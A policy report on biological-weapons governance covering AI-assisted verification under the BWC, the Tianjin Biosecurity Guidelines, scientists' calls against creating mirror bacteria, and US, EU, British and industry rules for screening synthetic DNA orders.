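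Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, gave more detail in Geneva on 15 December, at a lunchtime event during the annual meeting. The first question on the American flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" DiNanno said AI could improve the confidence-building measures and help governments collect information and fill in the forms. He said it could also flag research that might cause concern, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early, help investigators find out who was responsible, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. At the end he called for "new thinking" about measures that might lead to verification, but he did not connect verification with AI.

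When the Working Group met again in August 2026, the only working paper submitted by the opening day came from Iran. CBW Events' daily reports on that session mention no American proposal for an AI system. The United States may have pursued the idea elsewhere.

### What AI could check

The most promising use of AI is in handling the paperwork. By 9 December 2025 members had submitted 117 confidence-building reports for the year, the sixth annual record in a row, and a support unit of four people handles them. A language model could translate the reports, compare each with the previous year's and list missing answers. It could also help a small ministry prepare its first report. Mistakes would matter less here than in an accusation, because officials could correct the report before signing it.

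AI could also search public information for signs of a hidden programme, such as an institute that publishes work on a dangerous pathogen but does not appear in its country's report. The search would produce many false alarms, because secret weapons laboratories are rare. Suppose a program examines 10,000 laboratories, five of which hide weapons work. It detects four of the five and wrongly flags one in every hundred of the others. It would then flag about 104 laboratories, and only 4 per cent of them would be hiding weapons work. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the share would rise to 29 per cent.

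Nobody could measure these error rates with confidence. Developers would need many known examples of secret weapons work to train and test such a program, but only a few are available, and they predate the present technology. The program would also be limited to data that states and companies allow to become public. A careful government would keep its secret laboratory out of the scientific journals and could also plant misleading data, as American agencies once did to deceive Soviet intelligence.

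Vogel writes in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI systems are limited in their ability to infer a government's motives. She adds that they depend on information that people can quantify or write down, while past weapons programmes relied heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists acquire by doing the work and rarely record. An AI assessment based on every paper an institute has published may therefore still misjudge what its staff can do.

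Someone would also have to investigate an alarm, and the BWC gives nobody the right to enter the laboratory. AI might make access easier to accept. A program could, in principle, examine a plant's production records on the owner's computers and report only whether they matched the plant's declaration. This would be roughly equivalent to the missile-factory sensor in the 1987 treaty. But the owner would have to trust that the program leaked nothing, and the inspecting state would have to trust that the records were genuine. Someone would probably still have to visit the plant to compare the records with the equipment.

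Governments would also argue about the AI system. Guthrie asks whether a shared system might learn from classified information and then leak it, and whether states would trust conclusions they could not trace to evidence. Russia's complaint about Ukraine depended on the purpose of the laboratories' work, which an AI score would not have settled. If a model had rated the laboratories as suspicious, Russia would have cited the rating, the United States would have questioned the model's data, and the dispute would still have gone to the Security Council.

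### Is the offer worth pursuing?

In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, the American think-tank researcher Fluegel (2025) accepted that AI could not close the BWC's verification gap by itself, but thought diplomats were wrong to concentrate on the technical flaws. An American president had asked for verification after two decades of official reluctance, Russia had called the proposal "brilliant", and a Working Group already existed to take it up. Fluegel urged delegates to keep Trump's attention and to propose projects that would appeal to him. The United States could supply American AI tools to poorer members for medical research and for their confidence-building reports, which would serve Article X and help American companies spread their technology.

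Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, doubted that there was a proposal to build on. He had expected a concept note or a working paper and found neither. He thought the Geneva event was an elementary introduction to AI, with almost nothing about verification. Its speakers avoided a question about how to establish that an AI system worked and maintain people's confidence in it. He did consider the visit of such a senior official unusual and could remember only three earlier ones.

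Zanders was looking for a verification plan, while Fluegel thought that political attention was valuable even without one. Events since have supported Zanders on the plan. CBW Events records no American plan at the August session, and the United States has also questioned binding rules. Its proposal to concentrate on Articles I and II could still be part of a serious effort to make verification manageable.

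Fluegel's case has been less well tested, because it depended on other members responding quickly, and CBW Events' August reports do not mention any that did. He may have overstated how sudden the opening was, since in 2022 the United States had already accepted a mandate that included verification. Despite its praise, Russia raised objections that ended the annual meeting early that December.

His idea of exporting American tools also gives China and Russia reason for distrust, because the system would help the United States to lead in AI. That matters a lot if the system is to judge whether they are keeping the treaty, but much less if a program helps a health ministry fill in a form. The modest uses on DiNanno's list may therefore be easier to agree on than the system Trump announced.

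Specialists outside government have mostly supported a limited role for AI verification. NTI says that it must be part of a broader strategy, and recommends better confidence-building measures and an international assessment process modelled on the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts and a government's own officials review the country's readiness for health emergencies. *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025), delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee by Emma Ohlson of Pace University, called AI-based verification an opportunity to modernise the treaty, but said that states had a responsibility to pursue it in a way that reinforced confidence.

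### Prospects for the 2027 Review Conference

If the Working Group adopts its report in December 2026, the Review Conference will still have to approve the new bodies by consensus, and delegations will probably reopen parts of the text. Members have to choose the conference dates at their annual meeting, planned for 14 to 16 December. Meyer wants some decisions to take effect at the conference, so that members need not wait for the next one in 2032.

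That requires preparation. Under one plan for the science mechanism, its chair would draw up a list of experts for the conference to approve, so the chair would have to start work before the conference had created the mechanism. Guthrie suggests a special arrangement for the first appointments.

Some of the remaining disputes are easier to settle than others. Only the United States spoke against outside donors in August, so new instructions to its delegation could settle that question quickly. On refused exports, members have previously repeated old wording and left the disagreement unresolved. Compromise is harder on the role of consensus, because a state that insists on a veto over the new bodies has little reason to give it up, and the others have little reason to create bodies that one state can block.

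Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". In his view, members would not repeat the exercise and would be back where they stood in 2021. Guthrie also doubts that many governments would pay for four more years of talks, but he points out that negotiators often make their last concessions only when a deadline is close.

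Some individual delegates have begun to talk about using the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. Its members could work on investigating alleged attacks and on the scientific advice this requires without having to balance that work against cooperation, because the protocol has no equivalent of Article X. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would offer no way to examine a secret programme before an attack.

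## Restraint proposed by scientists: the Tianjin Guidelines and mirror bacteria

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under rules that matched a laboratory's containment to the estimated risk. The most hazardous experiments still had to wait. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda to concentrate on accidents, which biologists felt able to handle themselves. The BWC took effect a month later, when the Soviet Union was already setting out to use the same techniques for weapons.

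Scientists have since proposed restraints that do take weapons into account. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code from 2021, ask researchers to guard against the misuse of their work. In 2024 another group went further and asked the world not to build mirror bacteria at all. The code has become a small point of rivalry between the United States and China, but experts from both countries have so far agreed about the bacteria.

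### A code from Tianjin and Baltimore

The Guidelines began with a Chinese government proposal in 2015, according to Tianjin University. China and Pakistan then submitted a model code for biologists, written by scholars at the university, to the BWC's 2016 Review Conference. The university revised it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. They stayed in close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2022). The State Department also supported the American share of the work, according to the Johns Hopkins center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*.

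China later circulated the ten principles at the United Nations with Zhang Jun's *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*. Under the principles, scientists should use biology for peaceful purposes, know and obey the relevant laws, including the ban on biological weapons, and consider possible misuse at every stage of a project. Institutions should set up oversight and train their staff. The other principles cover the welfare of research participants, public engagement and international cooperation. The text encourages governments to put parts of the code into their own rules.

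The Tianjin Guidelines do not name any experiments that scientists should refuse to do, and nobody checks whether scientists follow them. For example, they ask scientists and journals to "strike a balance" between benefit and harm when publishing research, so a researcher with an alarming result must still decide where that balance lies. The guidelines could give a worried scientist grounds for raising a concern with a superior, but they would probably have done little inside Biopreparat, where scientists worked in secret on the state's orders.

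The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the Guidelines on 7 July 2021. The Chinese physician Depei Liu and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, were among those who signed its *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021). The Partnership also published an appeal for BWC members to endorse the Guidelines. The South China Morning Post reported that a senior Chinese diplomat presented them at a BWC symposium in Geneva while Beijing and Washington were arguing over the origins of COVID-19.

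### "Endorse", "acknowledge" or "take note"

The United States supported endorsing the Tianjin Guidelines in 2022, but when the BWC Working Group reached the sentence about them in August 2026, the American delegation proposed deleting it. Iran wanted the group to "take note" of the Guidelines instead of "acknowledging" them. China pointed out that an earlier text had said "endorse", and said that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. Russia indicated some opposition to the American position, according to CBW Events.

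Delegates can endorse, acknowledge or take note of a document without obliging laboratories to do anything. In diplomatic usage, endorsing a document means approving of it, while taking note of it may mean only that the delegates know it exists. Acknowledging it falls somewhere between the two.

CBW Events gives no American reason, so any explanation is an inference, but the most likely one is concern over who gets credit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its November 2025 arms control paper, presents China as a country that "actively offers its initiatives and solutions", and an approving reference in a BWC report would support that claim. The South China Morning Post described the effort behind the code as led by China and Pakistan, whereas Wang, Song and Zhang (2021), writing from Tianjin University, credited the international scientific community. Both descriptions are defensible,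 but the code's name mentions only a Chinese city, although Americans helped to write the code.

Alternatively, the United States may just have wanted a shorter text. In February 2026 delegations disagreed about whether to name outside bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), and the diplomat coordinating a related group of paragraphs tried to avoid "privileging specific initiatives", according to CBW Events. But a preference for brevity does not explain why the United States had accepted an endorsement four years earlier. An offer to adopt the ten principles without the Tianjin name would help distinguish the explanations, because if Washington accepted and Beijing refused, the dispute would be about credit.

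Because the code is voluntary, governments may also have found it easier to quarrel over. A government loses almost nothing by opposing a sentence about a voluntary code, and it can offer to restore the sentence in return for something it wants. Before opposing a binding inspection rule, it would have to consider what it would lose if its rivals escaped inspection too.

### What mirror bacteria would be

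Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It could function normally because its molecules would still fit one another, but they would fit poorly with those of other organisms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a receptor made for one form may miss the other.

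Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued against making one in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. They thought mirror bacteria could find enough food because some common nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist the breakdown that immune cells depend on and do not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might not eat them.

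Adamala and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the group had been sceptical when they began.

In 1975 the scientists at Asilomar let most experiments resume behind suitable barriers. Adamala and colleagues, however, rejected even mirror bacteria designed to survive only in a laboratory, because accidents happen and because others could later make a version without the safeguards. They also thought that medicines and other defences could protect only some people and places. The benefits seemed small compared with these risks, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

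The article therefore recommended different treatment for different kinds of work.

| Work | Recommendation in the 2024 article |
|---|---|
| Creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards | Neither permit nor fund it |
| Making a complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent it |
| Buying mirror forms of the components of DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring purchases |
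| Making individual mirror molecules for medicine or research | Add no new restrictions |
| Building synthetic cells of the ordinary kind | Continue most of it |
| Studying detection and immunity without making a mirror organism | Consider open, international programmes |

### Who signed, and how much time they thought there was

The article's 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, 16 members of national academies, and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, who had co-written the paper on the Guidelines. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that the group worked in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The article cited the Guidelines as an inspiration for the discussion it proposed, so the code influenced scientists while diplomats disagreed over how to mention it.

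*The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, published by Asimov Press, recounts that the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life, but both signed the warning against it. Stephen Ornes's article *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and that mirror bacteria emerged as a strong candidate. The foundation awarded a multi-million-dollar grant that year for work towards mirror cells.

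The signatories judged the ability to create mirror life to be at least a decade away, and two of them, writing in Think Global Health, put it at 10 to 30 years. Laboratories cannot yet make all the necessary mirror components, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary living bacterium entirely from non-living parts. George Church of Harvard, another signatory, sounded more worried in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, which quoted him as saying that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. His remark does not necessarily contradict the longer estimate, because starting is much easier than finishing.

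### From a warning to official statements

In February 2025, fifty years after the original Asilomar conference, another meeting there discussed the question. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Think Global Health reported that all known research with that goal had stopped.

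Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. The US National Academies opened a workshop on 29 September 2025, according to the agenda for *Mirror Image Biology* (2025), and another workshop took place in Washington four days later.

These meetings are not independent signs of concern. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the article's authors work with, requested the National Academies workshop and supported the Washington one, as the Washington organisers acknowledge in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. The fund also provides the secretariat for a policy group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, notes that mainstream public agencies paid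 for the early research, while much of the later campaign is associated with donors concerned about human extinction and the far future. The warning may still be right, but the long list of conferences is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

Funders have moved in the same direction. In 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative found no major international non-governmental funder with a policy on mirror biology. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), by February 2026 several American funders had said they would not support research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they paid for should avoid making it possible. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, had only added the subject to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

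UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for clear "red lines" and perhaps a dedicated global forum, well before the technology arrives. Both bodies only give advice. The British government has committed to working to identify and reduce the risks, including through international discussions, according to the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund's entry in GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

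In early 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly said that mirror organisms "should never be created" and called for national and international frameworks to guard against the danger. The statement followed unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists, so it commits neither government, but its wording is much stronger than "acknowledge".

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is meant to turn such statements into recommendations for governments. Its four co-chairs, who serve in a personal capacity, include Hamburg, who signed the endorsement of the Tianjin Guidelines, and Chenli Liu, who heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and co-wrote the *Science* article.

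### Useful molecules and a disputed line

Mirror molecules already exist, and some could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, also hopes for enzymes that degrade plastic, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He is trying to build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in every cell. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) called for an urgent effort to bridge divergent views on the research. He warns that some mirror molecules could be toxic or become pollutants.

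A mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that could make mirror drugs in a test tube, is difficult to classify because it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but that he could accept it if its makers never put it into a living organism or synthetic cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once several laboratories had one. A ban on the ribosome itself would be easier to apply, but it would stop lawful work on drugs because of what somebody else might do later.

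Fady considers a ban on research that aims directly at mirror life uncontroversial and is disappointed that major scientific bodies have not imposed one. But researchers could come close to creating a mirror cell without intending to. Gérard Escher of GESDA prefers clear, narrow red lines to a broad framework that tries to anticipate every danger. Such lines do not restrict medical research, but drawing them requires knowing which step toward a mirror cell is decisive.

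The size of the danger is also uncertain. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, Ireland reports, but the evidence on immunity is weaker. Some of the sugars that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. Fady wants laboratories to test the immune response, which they could do without making a mirror organism. The results might reassure people or strengthen the case for a ban, but tests on separate molecules cannot show exactly how a whole bacterium would behave.

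The BWC's ban depends on purpose, so it already prohibits a mirror bacterium intended as a weapon, even though nobody has yet made one. It would not cover a company that made the same bacterium to produce medicine, because that purpose is peaceful, but Adamala and colleagues would object just as strongly. One idea from exercises by the research organisation RAND is to ban mirror cells through the BWC. If the ban applied whatever the purpose, inspectors would not have to prove intent, but they would still need access to the laboratory.

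### Restraint before there is much to lose

The mirror bacteria debate supports the idea that restraint is easier before anyone has a product, a programme or a lead to protect. The US National Science Foundation, China's National Natural Science Foundation and the European Commission had all funded early work, but no industry depended on mirror cells and no army had planned to use them. Researchers could give up the distant goal of making mirror cells and still work on mirror molecules. Disagreement is sharpest over the mirror ribosome, where a ban would cause immediate losses.

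Governments competed over the Tianjin Guidelines even though the guidelines threatened no product or programme. China sponsored them from the start and brought them to a meeting where every delegation could object. By contrast, no single government sponsors the warning about mirror life, and no treaty conference has had to agree on a text about it. If one country proposed a mirror-life treaty named after one of its own cities, the present agreement might not last.

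Acting early is not enough either. Soviet leaders expanded their weapons programme in the early 1970s, when genetic engineering was only beginning and they had no lead in it to protect. They did so partly because they feared what the Americans might do with it. States have also accepted restraint on technologies that industry was already using. At the GESDA event, Escher and Adam Day of the United Nations University pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

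Mirror bacteria may differ from other dangers in that they would also harm whoever released them. In the earlier two-state example, a danger of this kind makes a hidden programme a bad choice however little a state trusts its rival. According to a Think Global Health article, it is hard to imagine anyone wanting such a weapon, except perhaps an extremist group seeking as much harm as possible. An agreement among governments would not persuade that group, so the article argues for keeping the technical barriers high.

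Commercial interest could also weaken governments' restraint. John Glass, another author of the *Science* article, told Noema that he could imagine a future drug company promising that its mirror organisms were contained and completely safe. A government that believed the promise would risk losing an industry if it refused to allow the work, while a rival country might allow it.

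## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of mirror-image DNA components. Many companies that make ordinary DNA already practise synthesis screening, which means checking each order and customer before delivery. Screening can stop someone who has a dangerous design but cannot make it. It does little to restrain a government, which can make DNA in its own laboratories. A state that supports screening therefore accepts limits on private buyers and sellers but not on its own programmes, which ought to make agreement easier than in the BWC talks.

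Companies started screening DNA orders before governments asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that gene synthesis was dual-use. Private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily.

### From order to delivery

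A customer sends the supplier a sequence, usually online. Software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags any stretch that resembles a dangerous one, which American policy calls a sequence of concern. If nothing matches, the supplier makes the DNA. Otherwise, an employee has to work out whether the flagged stretch is dangerous, because harmless microbes share many genes with harmful relatives. The American framework of 2024 let suppliers exempt sequences that matched a listed organism but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

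The employee then looks at the customer, the institution and the intended use. Suppose two people order the same gene from a dangerous virus. One works at a university laboratory known for vaccine research, which can show that it is allowed to handle such material. The other gives a private address and no reason for the order. The supplier would probably fill the first order and refuse the second, even though the software flagged both identically. As under the BWC, the decision depends on purpose, but a supplier can ask for evidence of that purpose and withhold the DNA until the customer answers.

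One lax supplier can undo much of this work, because a buyer refused by nine companies can still order from a tenth that does not screen. Sentinel Bio, an American non-profit that works on DNA security, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those did it well, 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. That would stop most buyers who chose a supplier at random, but not a buyer who knew which suppliers would fill the order.

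Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave a would-be attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to combine with certification, because laboratories that must buy from certified suppliers need to know which suppliers are certified. Reporting refused orders to the police helps because it makes the attempt itself risky, whereas a buyer who is only refused can try another supplier.

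Screening software also needs constant upkeep. In October 2025, a study in *Science* showed that AI-designed sequences exposed gaps in the software, and vendors issued fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

### Machines on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. It saves researchers the wait for a delivery, but it also bypasses the company employee who would have looked at each order, so a laboratory can make DNA without anyone outside knowing what it is.

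Regulators can check who buys a DNA synthesiser or require the manufacturer to build screening into it. The 2024 American framework covered sales and asked manufacturers to add screening. The policy that replaced it in November 2026 requires new machines to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, and allows offline use only under limited conditions that government scientists have tested (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

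The new rule does not cover benchtop synthesisers already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins, but does not require it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this problem in an interview with *Science*. The gap should narrow as old machines wear out, but few people are working to close it sooner. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

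### American rules since 2024

The United States has changed its rules twice in three years, and both versions depend on federal research money. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, as President Biden's executive order on AI had directed. Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy DNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers chose their own screening software and attested to their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is a paragraph on the company's website stating that the company complies.

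On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. The order restricted some research funding and told federal agencies to revise or replace the gene synthesis screening framework. It also asked for proposals for new laws within 180 days, according to *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) by ARI, an American advocacy group. ARI welcomed the request because a condition on federal grants does not bind laboratories that take no federal money. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported the funding condition, called for enforcement instead of voluntary statements by suppliers, and proposed a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

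The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. Until then, suppliers had to prepare for a stricter stage of the old framework, due to start on 13 October. That stage would require them to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even those that resembled nothing on a government list. The guidance on how to do this had still not appeared on 2 October, as Ram (2026) told lawyers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*.

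The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening keeps the funding condition but no longer relies on suppliers' own assurances that they comply. To sell to federally funded laboratories, a supplier must use a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the programs and the suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

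A laboratory that breaks the rule can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. According to NTI, compliance also affects federal payments under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. These penalties give universities a strong reason to control what their scientists buy, whether or not those scientists are concerned about biological weapons.

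Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that the move from voluntary screening to verified screening was real progress. He was less sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy but found some of its wording vague and thought the minimum length for screening left a gap. Gronvall pointed out that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural epidemics too.

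Only Congress can easily extend the rule to everyone else. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, joined by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, and would set up a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. Fines would be up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*.

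A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House of Representatives. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. Legislation would also remove another weakness of the November policy, which is that a later president could rewrite it without Congress's approval.

### Rules in other places

The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of the European Biotech Act, a package meant mainly to strengthen the industry. The rules would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, and would create an advisory group to monitor new dangers, including those from AI models, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. They are in a draft regulation, which would apply directly in every member state once adopted.

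The proposed regulation is not yet law. National ministers agreed on a negotiating position in June 2026, but only on the companion directive, which covers genetically modified microbes and organ processing, as ΚΥΠΕ's *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία* reported. The Austrian parliament was still debating the regulation as a proposal on 7 October.

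In October 2024, Britain published voluntary guidance on screening for suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop machines. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included biosecurity screening in ISO 20688-2, its 2024 standard for companies that make synthetic genes. Companies can adopt the standard to reassure customers, and governments or buyers can make it compulsory by writing it into laws or contracts.

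The oldest common screening rules come from the industry. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a screening protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The American health department issued its first guidance for suppliers in 2010.

China is the hardest country to place in this comparison. In November 2026 its National Health Commission tightened rules on human genetic resources (human tissue that contains DNA, and the information derived from it). Foreigners may not collect or keep this material in China, and nobody may send it abroad without the commission's approval, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*. These rules protect Chinese material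 from foreigners but do not cover orders for dangerous genes. It is unclear from public information whether Chinese suppliers have any legal duty to screen such orders.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 (replaced) | As a condition of federal funding | Federally funded buyers of DNA and machines | Suppliers vouched for themselves |
| US executive order, May 2025 | Binds federal agencies | The agencies told to replace the framework | The president's authority, though the replacement came 15 months late |
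| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | Federally funded institutions, as a goal | None of its own |
| US national policy, November 2026 | As a condition of federal funding | Federally funded buyers and the suppliers that want their business | NIST tests, loss of funding, fraud law |
| S. 3741, introduced January 2026 | Only if Congress passes it | All suppliers that sell to American customers | Audits, adversarial tests, fines |
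| British guidance, 2024 | No | Suppliers, customers and machine makers | None |
| EU Biotech Act proposal, December 2025 | Only once adopted | Sellers of certain high-risk products and benchtop machines | Screening and reporting duties, still open to amendment |
| Chinese rules on human genetic resources, November 2026 | Yes | Anyone handling Chinese human samples or data, but not DNA orders | State approval and customs procedures |
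| ISO 20688-2, 2024 | Only through a law or contract | Makers of synthetic genes | Audits of companies that seek certification |
| IGSC protocol, 2009 | By agreement among members | Member companies | Mainly trust between companies |

### A free tool from Geneva

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is a non-profit organisation in Geneva that grew out of work at NTI. It offers free screening software called the Common Mechanism, which a supplier can run on its own computers so that customers' designs stay private. The software compares each order with reference databases and flags the parts that need a closer look. The code is open, so a government or a rival company can inspect it. IBBIS also helps develop international standards and advises suppliers on checking customers.

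IBBIS's free screening software is most useful to small suppliers, and those in countries without screening guidance, that could not afford to develop their own software. But suppliers still have to pay someone to review flagged orders, and IBBIS has no power to inspect them or require them to screen orders. If the software passed NIST's tests, a small company could use it to qualify for the American market, and American rules would then put pressure on the company to screen.

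Tessa Alexanian, who led the development of the tool, moved to Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to run its DNA security programme. She and her colleagues acknowledge that screening might one day become less robust than they hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. This makes their case for screening today more credible, because advocates rarely say such things about their own cause.

### The price of being careful

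Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that the price of making a gene keeps falling, but reviewing a near match still takes up a well-paid employee's time. A hypothetical $100 review would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $2,000 order but 50 per cent to the cost of a $200 order. Careful companies therefore become less competitive as DNA gets cheaper.

Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA synthesis company, adds that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he warns that a supplier that doesn't screen may win those orders. Each company would therefore earn more by not screening, whatever its competitors did, even though all would suffer if someone used synthetic DNA in an attack. The two states tempted to hide weapons programmes faced the same Prisoner's Dilemma.

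Companies can escape the dilemma more easily than states can because their screening is fairly simple to test. An inspector can place a test order and see whether the supplier notices it, without entering the building or learning anything about other customers. NIST's planned tests of suppliers depend on this. The BWC has no similar method, which is one reason why states fear both cheating by others and inspections of their own facilities.

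If this account is right, companies that already screen should want the government to make everyone do it, and many of them do want this. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter that called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, one of the organisers. The AI companies gave up little by signing, since they do not sell DNA, and strict screening would give them a second line of defence if the safeguards in their own models failed.

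Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* had earlier recommended voluntary guidelines because regulations are slow to write and hard to revise as technology changes. The confusion before October 2026 showed that this problem is real, and NTI would address it by having the Commerce Department review its rules every two years. Gammack thinks voluntary cooperation cannot protect an industry in which one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

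Large suppliers support a common screening rule partly out of self-interest. They already pay for screening, so the rule would cost them little and raise the costs of cheaper competitors. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* presents this as an advantage, arguing that companies unwilling to meet American standards would lose access to the world's largest synthesis market. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also supports binding rules but lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule for their own benefit, among the risks. Her *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) recommends, among other measures, building up independent American screening companies. Suppliers that do not screen have reasons to stay out of the debate, so the signatures on an open letter cannot show what the whole industry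 wants.

### Do governments fear burdening their own firms?

The American policy leaves privately funded laboratories alone, but this may reflect the limits of presidential power more than worry about competition. The White House can attach conditions to grants on its own authority, whereas ARI thought that agencies needed clearer permission from Congress to regulate everyone. The policy's preamble is better evidence of how the government viewed competition. According to NTI, it notes that responsible companies have had to compete against those that skip safeguards, which is an argument for wider rules.

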